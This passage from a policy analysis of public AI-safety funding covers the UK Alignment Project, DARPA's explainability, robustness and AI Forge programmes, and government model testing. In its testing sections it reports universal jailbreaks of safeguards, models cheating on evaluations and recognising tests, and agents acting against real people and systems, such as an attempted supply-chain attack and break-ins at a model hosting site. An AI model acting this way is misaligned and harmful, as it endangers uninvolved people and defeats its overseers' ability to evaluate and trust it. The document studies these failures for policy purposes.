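and the checker has done less than 1 per cent of the original work. The system cannot prepare a convincing lie, because it commits to its answer before it knows the lists. An interactive proof extends this to harder problems by letting the checker ask a series of unpredictable questions.

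Unlike multiplication, many questions about AI safety depend partly on human judgement, which nobody can write down as a calculation. One example is whether a medical research plan is too risky. A proof that an honest strategy would win also doesn't show that a model will learn that strategy during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that learning should be at the centre of this research.

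Companies do fund research on debate. OpenAI, for example, paid for the experiments that uncovered obfuscated arguments. But a company can test debate on its current models and see some benefit within months, while a theorem about much more capable systems may not affect its products for years.

### Learning theory, statistics and physics

Another project is meant to explain mathematically how training could produce an AI system that poses a catastrophic risk. Benjamin Van Roy leads it at Stanford, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. A company has little to gain from a proof that ordinary training can produce such a system, and the proof could strengthen the case for regulation. A second Stanford project, on what data an AI system needs to learn people's honest preferences, is closer to the research on human feedback that companies already fund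 heavily.

Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four Canadian projects, including one by Bei Jiang on failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. To be 95 per cent confident that a model fails less than once in a million requests, testers need about three million requests without a failure. Statisticians can sometimes save most of this work by breaking a rare event into steps. If six things must go wrong in turn, and each goes wrong in a tenth of the cases that reach it, testers can estimate each step from a few hundred cases and multiply:

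(1/10)^6 = 1 in 1,000,000

Finding steps like these inside a language model is the hard part. Banks and hospitals would value the result, so companies have some reason to fund the work. They probably have less reason to publish figures that buyers could compare with a competitor's.

The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. Developers could then better predict which of many possible models training will produce. The project will also test whether the method trains models faster and improves their performance. If it does, companies will want it for reasons other than safety, and public money will have helped them build more capable models.

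### Early results

The economists' paper appeared in September 2026 and the paper on interactive proofs in July. Other researchers cited both within three months. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) cites the proof paper, and *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) cites the economists' paper. These citations show that specialists have noticed the work, but not that any company has changed how it trains or tests a model.

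A third paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), received money from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Midtraining is a stage between a model's initial training and its final tuning, when developers can add documents about how it should behave. Six months earlier, OpenAI had published its own study of how far this method generalises. An outside test of a method that companies use is still worth having, but the public grant probably added less here than in economics, because the paper had a second funder and a company was already working on the subject.

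### Whether the research would have happened anyway

The institute tried to fund neglected work. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* explains that the fund deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community underrates, and the official grant listing invited people who had never considered the subject. Attracting newcomers matters because the field has few researchers. At £200,000 each, £27 million would pay for 135 researchers for a year, which is more than a fifth of the field.

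A grant that persuades a Yale economist to work on AI takes nobody away from other safety research. The gain is less clear when the recipients already work on AI safety. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen reported that its grant would pay five researchers for two years to study whether models can detect when they are being tested. Its three group leaders already specialised in safety, so how much research the grant adds depends on whom they hired and what those people would have done otherwise.

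The roughly 740 rejected applications show that many people wanted funding, but some of the applicants may have done the research without it. Another UK AI Security Institute scheme, the Challenge Fund, asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the institute's *Grants*. The Alignment Project had a weaker rule. Applicants had to explain why they needed the money, but need was not one of the five selection criteria, which were relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. A project that could have been funded elsewhere could therefore still score full marks.

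The institute could get better evidence of additionality by asking the 41 shortlisted applicants it turned down, a year or two later, whether their research had gone ahead. If 10 of them had done the research without the grant, the rate would be 24 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 14 to 39 per cent. The share of winners who would have gone ahead without a grant might be higher, since better proposals find other money more easily. Even so, the survey would cost little and be far more informative than the number of applications.

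### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains why the company contributes to the project. OpenAI concentrates on research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, and sees no comparative advantage for companies in many other kinds of research, including conceptual and theoretical research. This supports the case for public grants for theoretical work, though OpenAI also has an interest in appearing to support independent research.

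Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, similarly wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that companies' safety work falls in a fairly narrow range, partly because staff concentrate on what only a company can do and partly because of culture and groupthink. Companies also seem to prefer more immediate problems when they choose projects for outsiders. For example, the *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists projects on detecting biological threats, monitoring AI agents and testing for cyberattacks.

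OpenAI says that its money did not influence the selection process and only let the UK AI Security Institute fund additional projects it had already vetted. Applications had closed five months before OpenAI joined, which supports this claim. Anthropic, however, backed the fund from the beginning, and Zico Kolter, one of the fund's expert advisers, sits on OpenAI's board. The institute's *How to apply* also allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria, so a backer could decline, without outsiders knowing, to support research that might embarrass it.

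The economists' criticism of pre-release testing is some evidence that grant holders feel free to reach unwelcome conclusions. Having companies pay into a common pool, with no say over individual grants, would be a stronger safeguard. The institute could also guarantee every grant holder the right to publish. In the first round, publication terms varied by funder and project, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

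Company contributions also make it harder to work out what the public money added. The fund brought £5.6 million of new money into safety research if OpenAI would otherwise have spent its contribution on a product, but only moved research outside the company if OpenAI would have spent it on its own safety team. It is unclear from OpenAI's announcement which is closer to the truth.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised up to £200 million in resources for a British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That is about seven times the size of the whole Alignment Project. The laboratory's subject is more practical, but an ambitious government could ask for similar contributions to theory.

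### Academic timetables and new models

Applications closed in September 2025, the institute announced the awards in February 2026, and most projects last between six months and two years. A two-year study of how models behave in tests may therefore end in 2028 with findings about models that are no longer used. Theoretical work is less likely to become outdated because a correct theorem stays correct, although new training methods could make its assumptions irrelevant.

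The institute recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, and expected work to start about two weeks after the agreement was signed. Applicants pointed out that they could not recruit anyone that quickly. The institute agreed to allow time for hiring, but a tight schedule still favours groups that already have staff, and these groups are less likely to bring new people into the field.

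### The second round

In February 2026, the UK government promised a second round that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In March, the UK AI Security Institute was still telling applicants to expect one. By August, the institute said on the fund's homepage, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It gave no reason for the change but expected to offer other academic grants.

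Staff departures may partly explain the missing round. Irving announced in May that he was leaving for family reasons, and has since co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that does alignment research. Other members of the institute's alignment team, which ran the fund, joined Resolution too. The institute has published nothing that connects these departures with the missing round, and it might equally have wanted to see results before spending more.

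Waiting for results can be sensible, but an unexplained gap harms people who planned around the promised date. The institute had told rejected applicants they could revise their proposals for a future round, and some probably spent months doing so. When ARIA cancelled its machine-learning round, it at least explained why, which helped applicants decide whether to look for money elsewhere or change the project.

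Irregular funding harms people early in their careers most. A tenured professor can try AI safety for a year and return to economics, but a doctoral student needs about four years of support, and the Alignment Project would pay only for the part of a doctorate that fell within a project. The four Canadian projects get $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year. Few good students will switch fields for such short funding unless their university promises to cover the rest.

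This also limits the fund's influence on companies. Arora and colleagues found that trained people matter far more to companies than papers do. A single round of short grants mostly produces papers, and it may attract people from other fields only long enough for them to learn which problems are important.

The institute could have spread the same money over a longer period. It could have funded 40 projects at the average grant, held back £9 million of the £27 million, and later given the best 20 projects the same amount again. Trying 20 fewer ideas at the start would have been a loss, because nobody knows in advance which will work. But the institute would have chosen the second grants after seeing results, and every team would have known from the start that it could earn a second grant.

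## DARPA on explainable and robust AI, from 2017 to AI Forge

AI Forge began in June 2026. DARPA runs it with the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the US government's AI standards centre. Like the Alignment Project, it pays for short university projects, but it gives AI companies a larger role. Eight frontier companies helped choose its research topics, and DARPA has promised university teams access to frontier models and computing power.

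DARPA had already worked on some of the same problems. Its Explainable AI programme tried to make AI systems give reasons users could understand, and its GARD programme looked for defences against inputs designed to fool a model. Both began before large language models were in wide use, and those models have since undermined several of the programmes' assumptions.

### Reasons that a user can check

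According to Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, DARPA announced its Explainable AI programme in 2016 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), the programme's manager, Gunning, listed questions that a user should be able to ask an AI system, such as why it did something, when it fails and how to correct an error.

Gunning and Aha describe three tasks in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Some teams developed models that were easier to explain and designed ways to present the explanations, while another team studied the psychology of what makes an explanation useful. DARPA also wanted the new models to stay accurate, which ruled out simply returning to older methods.

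A model whose workings are fully visible can still be too complex to follow. A decision tree, for instance, reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, but *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) points out that few people would understand a decision any better from a poster of a tree with thousands of branching points.

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI* (2025) quotes DARPA's official wording, which says users should "appropriately trust" AI systems. More trust is not always better. Suppose an AI system labels 800 of 1,000 aerial photographs correctly, and an analyst working without explanations corrects 60 of the errors, for a total of 860. If explanations help the analyst correct another 50, the total rises to 910. But if they are so convincing that the analyst stops checking, the total falls to 800, even though the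 analyst trusts the system more.

### Explanations in a StarCraft game

A study therefore has to measure what people do with an explanation, as well as whether they like it. One DARPA team described its attempt in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021). Volunteers played a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II, first alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the same kind of helper after seeing explanations of its behaviour. They could click any of the helper's actions on a timeline to see an analysis of it.

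The players chose when to use the helper, which was good at some parts of the task and bad at others, so they had a strong reason to learn its weaknesses. The researchers recorded how well people played and what they believed about the AI. A study like this has to separate the effect of the explanations from that of practice, because most players improve with each game.

In its user studies, the team had difficulty explaining a very technical system to people who were not AI developers. Many researchers avoided this problem by not testing explanations on people. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of the whole field, analysed 97 papers from the previous five years that did include such tests. It concluded that such tests were still rare and drew on hardly any cognitive or social science. Explanations had spread faster in recommender systems, such as those that suggest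 films, than in other applications, but DARPA wanted them for military decisions.

Companies were developing ways to explain AI models at the same time as DARPA. In 2017 Google researchers published integrated gradients, a widely used way to estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's answer. DARPA's money probably added less to such methods than to the slow, expensive work of testing explanations on people.

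### GARD and inputs designed to deceive

DARPA announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) in 2019. An attacker can change a photograph of a stop sign so slightly that nobody notices, yet make a model misidentify the sign. GARD's researchers wanted defences that would work against broad classes of attack, because a defence against one known attack often fails once the attacker adapts.

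A simplified model shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose an image consists of 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. A clear photograph of a stop sign scores 10. An attacker who knows the weights changes every number by just 0.01, always in the direction that lowers the score:

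150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15

The score drops to −5, and the model no longer detects the stop sign. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the score by only about 0.04. Real image models are more complicated, but small changes can add up in much the same way.

GARD's teams released a testing platform called Armory and extended a free toolbox of attacks and defences that IBM had first published in 2018, before GARD began. Some of the work on the toolbox would probably have continued without DARPA. A common testing platform is less likely to be built without public funding, because one company gains little from making its defences easy to compare with everyone else's.

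### What language models changed

A modern chatbot can answer all of Gunning's questions in fluent prose, but its explanation of a decision is also generated text and may not describe the process that produced the decision. The difficulty has shifted since 2017 from getting an AI system to explain itself at all to finding out whether its explanation is true. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide for university teams, warns that automated explanations could become "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much.

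The Explainable AI program also dealt mostly with systems that researchers could build themselves. The StarCraft team chose a task that it could feasibly train an agent to do. No university can train a frontier model, so a team that wants to explain one depends on the company that owns it.

Users now need to know why an agent took a whole series of actions, because it may set itself a goal, use several tools and store notes for later. Attackers also have more options, such as hiding instructions in a document that an agent reads or probing a system repeatedly until they find a weakness.

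DARPA kept funding AI between the two attempts. It spent more than $2 billion on AI for national security after 2018, according to its *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, and some of that money paid for research on explanation and assurance. The newer programme therefore reflects changes in the technology at least as much as a lack of earlier funding.

### Fifteen challenges

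FAS, a think tank of scientists in Washington, urged the government to prioritise research on AI assurance and security in its AI Action Plan. The plan, published in July 2025, called for a DARPA programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with the eight frontier companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The programme's first report set out 15 challenges, which the table shortens.

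| Interpretability | Control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal causes of a model's behaviour | Steerable models | Poisoned training data |
| Failures that emerge after many steps | Records of a system's origins and changes | Attackers that adapt |
| Automated explanations | Secure containment of agents | Attacks on teams of agents |
| Agents' plans and actions | Intervention while an agent is running | Attacks on systems that keep learning |
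| Evaluation of AI for scientific discovery | Tests that predict real performance | Credible measures of robustness |

DARPA promised in its launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), to revisit the list every six months. The second version came out later in 2026. It has nine challenges under four headings, of which assurance is new, according to *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform. By then, the standards centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

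The assurance heading partly regrouped earlier work. Checking scientific results that exceed human expertise moved there from interpretability. The other assurance challenge, justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change, is close to the earlier challenge on predictive tests. Attacks on teams of agents no longer have their own challenge, although researchers could still study them under the broader one on adaptive adversaries. This is unfortunate because accidents and attacks involving several companies' agents are among the subjects that companies have least reason to study.

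### Finding the cause of a decision

The first interpretability challenge is to find which parts of a model cause its decisions, well enough that an operator can predict its behaviour. DARPA contrasts this with methods that find only a correlation and show that some feature "mattered".

Suppose a model sorts aerial photographs of lorries into military and civilian. Researchers find two internal signals that are usually strong when the answer is "military". One responds to camouflage paint and the other to snow. A method that looked only for correlations would pick out both.

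To find the cause, the researchers take 1,000 photographs that the model labelled military and run them through it again, suppressing one signal at a time. Suppressing the camouflage signal changes 20 answers, while suppressing the snow signal changes 600. The model has mostly learned to recognise snow, perhaps because the military photographs in its training data came from winter exercises. The researchers can therefore predict that it will mistake civilian lorries for military ones in winter, and test this on new photographs.

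Experiments like this have known weaknesses. Suppressing a signal can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Another part of the model may also compensate for the missing signal, so the camouflage signal could be important even though suppressing it had little effect.

The larger obstacle is the number of combinations. If a model has a million such signals and a computer tests one a second, testing them all takes less than twelve days, but testing every pair takes almost 16,000 years. Researchers need a way to decide which combinations are worth testing, and it has to keep working when the model's behaviour shifts during a mission.

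DARPA could judge the results by a stricter version of the Explainable AI user studies. It could show the diagnosis to half of a group of operators, ask all of them to predict where the model will fail, and then run the model. If the operators who saw the diagnosis predict no better than the others, it has not helped them, even if they like it.

### Tests that predict performance

The last control challenge is to build tests whose results predict how an AI agent will perform in real use. DARPA argues that today's fixed benchmarks do not predict this, because they leave out the complications of real operations and because a capable agent may learn to recognise a test.

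Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 5 per cent of real tasks. It recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. The measured failure rate is then

10% × 5% = 0.5%

which is a tenth of the true rate. Adding thousands of tests of the same kind would make this wrong answer look more precise.

DARPA wants testers to interfere with the agent's surroundings instead of only watching it work. If the agent plans supply deliveries, they might cut its communications halfway through, close a road or send it two reports that contradict each other. Say the agent succeeds 98 per cent of the time in ordinary conditions and 60 per cent of the time when communications fail. If a fifth of real missions lose communications, the predicted success rate is

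(0.8 × 98%) + (0.2 × 60%) = 90.4%

A university can measure the 98 and the 60, but only the armed forces know how often communications fail, and they may not want to publish that rate. AI Forge pays for fundamental research that teams can share openly, so many teams will have to guess such rates or use invented missions.

The average also doesn't show how often the most serious failures occur. If the agent's rare mistakes include sending fuel to the enemy, a commander needs a separate estimate for those, and DARPA asks for one. The test results would then be combined with evidence from interpretability, monitoring and containment in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

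To check whether a test predicts an agent's performance, researchers would have to record their predictions before the agent goes into use and compare them with what happened later. A one-year project leaves little time for that, so DARPA or the armed forces would need to keep the records after the university team had finished.

### Awards and conditions

In June, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, described several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each for a project lasting up to a year. The first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million including overheads, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. That would pay for five or six researchers for a year at the £200,000 each assumed earlier.

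Neither the request nor the launch announcement gives a total budget. Six projects a year at the cap would cost $9 million, about a quarter of the Alignment Project's £27 million, not counting computing. GovSignals' page lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results.

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the competition. A university may submit one five-page proposal per cycle on one challenge. A governing council chooses which teams will present their ideas in person or online, then picks the winners, who demonstrate their results to the council at the end of the year. This schedule is quick by academic standards, and DARPA asked universities whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of selection.

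The participants range from MIT and Berkeley to the University of Central Arkansas, and many have no established AI safety group. If teams from those universities win, AI Forge may bring new people into the field instead of moving existing specialists around. Each university can submit only one proposal, so a large one with several good groups has to choose between them. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead a project, though other researchers may take part with approval.

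Unsuccessful teams can revise their proposals and resubmit them about six months later, a regular opportunity that the Alignment Project's applicants did not have. But the revised proposals must fit the new list of challenges. A group that spent the summer planning work on systems that keep learning would have found no challenge with that title in the second version of the list. Frequent revision helps DARPA avoid topics that companies have already solved, but it is hard on anyone who needs to promise a student several years of work.

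### Whether companies would do it anyway

DARPA justifies public funding on the grounds that these challenges "lack immediate commercial payoff" and are not the main focus of private industry. ARI, an advocacy group, similarly calls the shortage of assurance research a market failure that government can help to fix. It points to the record of public medical research. But drug companies can patent what they build on public science, whereas a company that adopts a published safety test may gain very little from it.

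DARPA's premise is hard to accept for interpretability as a whole. Interpretability was the second most common subject in the safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have teams working on it. Control looks more neglected, because Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it. But DARPA defines control more broadly than they do, as any technique that makes AI systems reliably do what people intend. That definition includes much of the research on human feedback, which was the companies' largest topic.

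The premise holds for some of the challenges but not others. Companies that sell agents need to find out why an agent went wrong, and companies that sell AI for scientific research have to convince customers that its discoveries are real, so both can expect to earn money from this work. They have less reason to study how an agent behaves when an enemy is jamming its communications, or how an operator with a few seconds to decide should use an explanation. Public money is more likely to add something in these areas, although the results may be less useful outside the military.

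The eight companies could have told DARPA which problems they were already solving, but they also had a reason to choose research they wanted someone else to pay for. DARPA tells companies on its programme page that AI Forge will let them use top university talent, gain credibility in national security and help shape how the government verifies AI systems. These are commercial benefits, even if they take time to arrive.

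A better argument for the programme is that the research is "pre-competitive", meaning rivals can share it and still compete on their products. AI Forge expects teams to release their results under a permissive open-source licence, such as Apache 2.0. Even if a company has already done similar work in private, other developers and outside testers would gain a version they can use. DARPA also hopes early results will persuade companies to invest in the same subjects, an effect known as crowding in.

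DARPA could find out more cheaply how much its grants add. Before each award, it could ask companies in confidence whether they plan to do the same work within two years, and later check their answers against what they published. Companies might understate their plans to get free research, but DARPA could easily spot a company that did so repeatedly.

Some of the money will also make AI more capable or speed up its use. The challenge on scientific discovery includes advancing systems that can do research on their own, and the one on continual learning is based on the assumption that the benefits of such systems outweigh the risks. A senior NSF official said in the foundation's announcement that AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities". A funder concerned mainly with safety would not count all of this work as additional safety research.

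### Proofs inside the model

DARPA's CLARA programme, whose proposals were due in April 2026, funds teams to build machine-learning systems that use logical reasoning in their own training and decisions, so that a person can check the steps. Most Explainable AI methods instead add an explanation after the model has made its decision. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) limits each team to $2 million over two years.

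Real decisions involve uncertainty, so the logic has to handle probabilities. Suppose a hospital's rule is to operate only if a patient has a tumour and can tolerate surgery. One learned model puts the chance of a tumour at 90 to 95 per cent, and another puts the chance of tolerating surgery at 80 to 90 per cent. If nobody knows how the two are related, the chance that both are true is at least

90% + 80% − 100% = 70%

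and at most 90 per cent. A doctor can check that reasoning in a minute, although the two learned estimates might still be wrong.

The logic cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. One applicant asked how likely it must be that terrorists are using a school before an attack that endangers a school bus is acceptable. DARPA replied only that CLARA concerns how a system should express probabilities and its uncertainty about them.

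DARPA's definition of assurance for CLARA includes "strong explainability to humans". But DARPA does not expect the teams building these systems to need ethics approval for human studies, so any such tests would fall to its independent evaluators. After DARPA's Explainable AI program, it would be a mistake to assume that people can follow an explanation just because each step is logically correct.

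### Access to models and computing power

CLARA's teams must pay for computing out of their $2 million, and DARPA does not expect to give them access to any models. AI Forge teams can request the computing or model credits they need, and these do not count towards the $1.5 million. GovSignals lists no fixed limit on credits per project, only a requirement to justify the estimate. A CLARA team that needs $500,000 of computing has to spend a quarter of its grant on it, while an AI Forge team could spend its whole grant on people and travel.

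Credits help most with research that needs many runs of a model, such as large experiments on teams of agents. But in the first cycle, AI Forge provides models through the cloud and does not let teams host them. If teams can only send requests and read the answers, they can trace an agent's failures from the outside but can't find the internal causes of a decision.

Researchers can look for internal causes in models with released weights. To study a private model, they could have the company run their experiments on its own servers and send back the measurements without releasing the weights. The company would see every experiment, so the researchers would need a firm right to publish results that embarrassed it. DARPA has already told universities that company representatives who join the forum may read the universities' responses to the request for information.

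The NSF had already supported university research on safe AI through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants, which it began in 2023 with money from Open Philanthropy. AI Forge can add access to the internal workings of private models, which universities cannot buy. Other groups may need time more than access, since 12-month projects, like the Alignment Project's short grants, suit doctoral students poorly.

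Access also has to last longer than the grant. If a team reports in 2027 that it has found the cause of a dangerous behaviour in a private model, other researchers can check the result only if they can study the same version of that model. The company may have replaced it by then. DARPA could require companies to keep each model available to other approved researchers for two or three years after a project ends. Companies would need some computing power to do this, but they would not have to reveal any secrets they had not already shared.

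## Independent testing of frontier models

Britain and the United States both have government institutes that test frontier AI models, in some cases before release. Companies test the same models with more money and far better access. Public funding can still add an independent assessment, which a company cannot provide for its own product, however good its research is.

### Why a developer's own verdict counts for less

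Buyers and regulators don't fully trust a developer's favourable test results because they can't see how the developer got them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that companies rarely publish exact test conditions, and that outsiders can't tell whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret, so more openness would solve only part of the problem.

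An invented example shows how large the discount can be. A hospital thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a new model is safe enough for its purposes. It expects an independent tester to pass 95 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is safe rises to

(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 95%

The developer can choose its own tests and repeat them until the results look good. The hospital therefore expects the developer to pass 99 per cent of its safe models and 80 per cent of its unsafe ones. By the same formula, a pass from the developer raises the chance that a model is safe to only 83 per cent.

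A hospital can't distinguish a scrupulous developer, even one with better tests than anyone else's, from a careless one, so better research inside the company does little to reassure the hospital. Rival developers have the same difficulty. A company that delays a model because of a risk can't be sure that a competitor means the same thing by "safe", which gives it less reason to delay the next one.

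### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which also ran the Alignment Project, has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It studies how much models help with cyberattacks, how well safeguards prevent misuse, and whether models could copy themselves, manipulate people or otherwise escape control. AISI's American counterpart was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the government renamed it in the autumn of 2026, and most of the published work uses the older name.

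| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million (about $88 million) | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Access to private models | Voluntary agreements with companies | Voluntary agreements with companies |
| Publication | Frequent | Largely stopped in June 2026 |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts $5 million a year from a two-year, $10 million loan. The gap may soon widen, because AISI will get another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say over what period, but if spread over three years, the money would raise AISI's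 annual budget by about 60 per cent.

AISI also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, which lets it run large experiments on models with released weights without needing permission. It needs the developer's consent to experiment on private models. Its agreements with companies give it early access to some models and insight into how the companies develop them.

### Evaluations of GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3

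AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. According to the technology site Digital Today, the model succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time on AISI's hardest set of short hacking tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos. One task was to work out how a program functioned without its source code. GPT-5.5 took less than 11 minutes, whereas a human expert might need 12 hours.

AISI then had GPT-5.5 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take an expert about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts. It failed on a second simulation, of an industrial control system, as every other model has.

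AISI's most useful finding was a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's safeguards, a single technique for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, even when the model was acting as an agent over several turns. The outside testers found the technique even though OpenAI knew exactly which requests its safeguards had to stop.

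In July, the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. A warning is most useful before the weights are published. The testers gave Kimi K3 an initial foothold in the same simulated company network, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed. In a separate set of 41 tasks, the leading American models took full control of the target program in 20 and Kimi K3 in none, The Decoder reports.

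Ten attempts are too few to rank the models on the simulated network. Two successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from 3 to 56 per cent, and one in ten with a rate from almost zero to 45 per cent. The 41 tasks provide much clearer evidence. Kimi K3 completed none of them, so its true rate on such tasks is probably below 9 per cent.

### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

These evaluations are a service in which testers examine a particular model and report what it did. The science of testing is about what such results mean. A test result loses most of its value when the company replaces the model, but a better method helps everyone who tests models afterwards. Any one company gets little of that benefit, so the science is a stronger candidate for public money than the service.

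One problem is realism. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, no security monitoring and no penalty for setting off alarms, as The Decoder pointed out. Imagine an agent that completes the 32-step attack every time in the simulation, and a real network whose defenders have a 2 per cent chance of noticing each step. The agent gets through unnoticed about half the time:

0.98^32 = 52%

If the defenders have a 10 per cent chance of noticing each step, the figure falls to 3 per cent. The simulation can't show which assumption is closer to the truth, and this matters more than whether a model completes the attack in two or four attempts out of ten.

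Test results also depend on how much computing an agent may use on each task. Testers usually cap this amount, and AISI found that raising the cap changed how capable models seemed and how fast they appeared to be improving. A finding that a model cannot do a task therefore applies only up to the cap, and an attacker may use more computing. AISI has released a free tool that stops a test once its estimate is precise enough, which leaves more computing for tests that need a higher cap.

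Scores can also mislead because models cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A tester who looks only at the final answer may credit a model with a skill it lacks. Someone therefore has to read what the model did, but a single long run can produce more text than a person can easily check.

Models may also recognise a test, as DARPA warned when it set AI Forge's challenges. AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, into a closed environment on its research platform and took precautions to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable, partly because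 models can be aware of evaluations.

### Agents that acted outside their tests

In the summer of 2026, several models under test took action against real targets. In one case, AISI had given its agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to find out what they could do, according to its *Incident Report*. From 25 to 28 July, the agents made 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations, according to extracts that the programmer Simon Willison published from its technical report.

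In the most serious instance, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. It opened an account on a code-sharing site and approached the maintainer of a real project. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

Companies had similar incidents in their own tests. OpenAI's models tried to break into the AI model hosting site Hugging Face, and Hugging Face had to work hard to keep them out. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

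Anthropic's disclosures show that a company will sometimes report its own failures. But outsiders can't check whether it has reported all of them, and the company decides how to describe each one. AISI, which had a reputation to protect but no product, published a technical report and then a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for the same kind of behaviour and reported in September that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings can be true, because a model can violate fewer restrictions overall and still violate an important one more often. A customer who read only OpenAI's summary would not have learned about the increase.

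The simulations can't show for certain how Astra would act against real targets. AISI is unsure how far Mythos 5 realised in July that it was dealing with real people. An agent may behave unusually well if it recognises a test, or do things it would otherwise avoid if it mistakes the real world for one. Testers need to know whether an agent thinks it is being tested, but at present they often don't.

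AISI's tests were also unsafe, despite its independence. Its agents targeted people who had never agreed to take part. AISI has since tightened its security and described the work that remains, but an institute that runs dangerous tests needs outside scrutiny as much as the companies do.

### Comparisons between developers

A comparison is fair only if every model gets the same tasks, computing budget and amount of help. AISI uses short tasks at four levels of difficulty to measure particular hacking skills, and simulated networks to test whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack.

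AISI found in July 2026 that two leading models with released weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best private models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap matters to governments because users who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. If the estimate is right, a safeguard on a new private model may delay wide access to its hacking abilities by only about half a year.

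Safeguards are harder to compare than abilities. OpenAI supplied the malicious requests for the GPT-5.5 test. If each company supplies its own, one company's requests may be much easier to block than another's. A public tester could write a common set of requests, keep it secret and replace part of it each year. A company is poorly placed to do this because its rivals would suspect it of choosing requests that its own model handled well.

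### Safety cases

Even good test results need an argument for why they show that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case, a form of the assurance case that DARPA wants for AI agents, sets out that argument and its evidence. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and its users now include carmakers and hospitals. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and AISI began a research programme on them in 2024.

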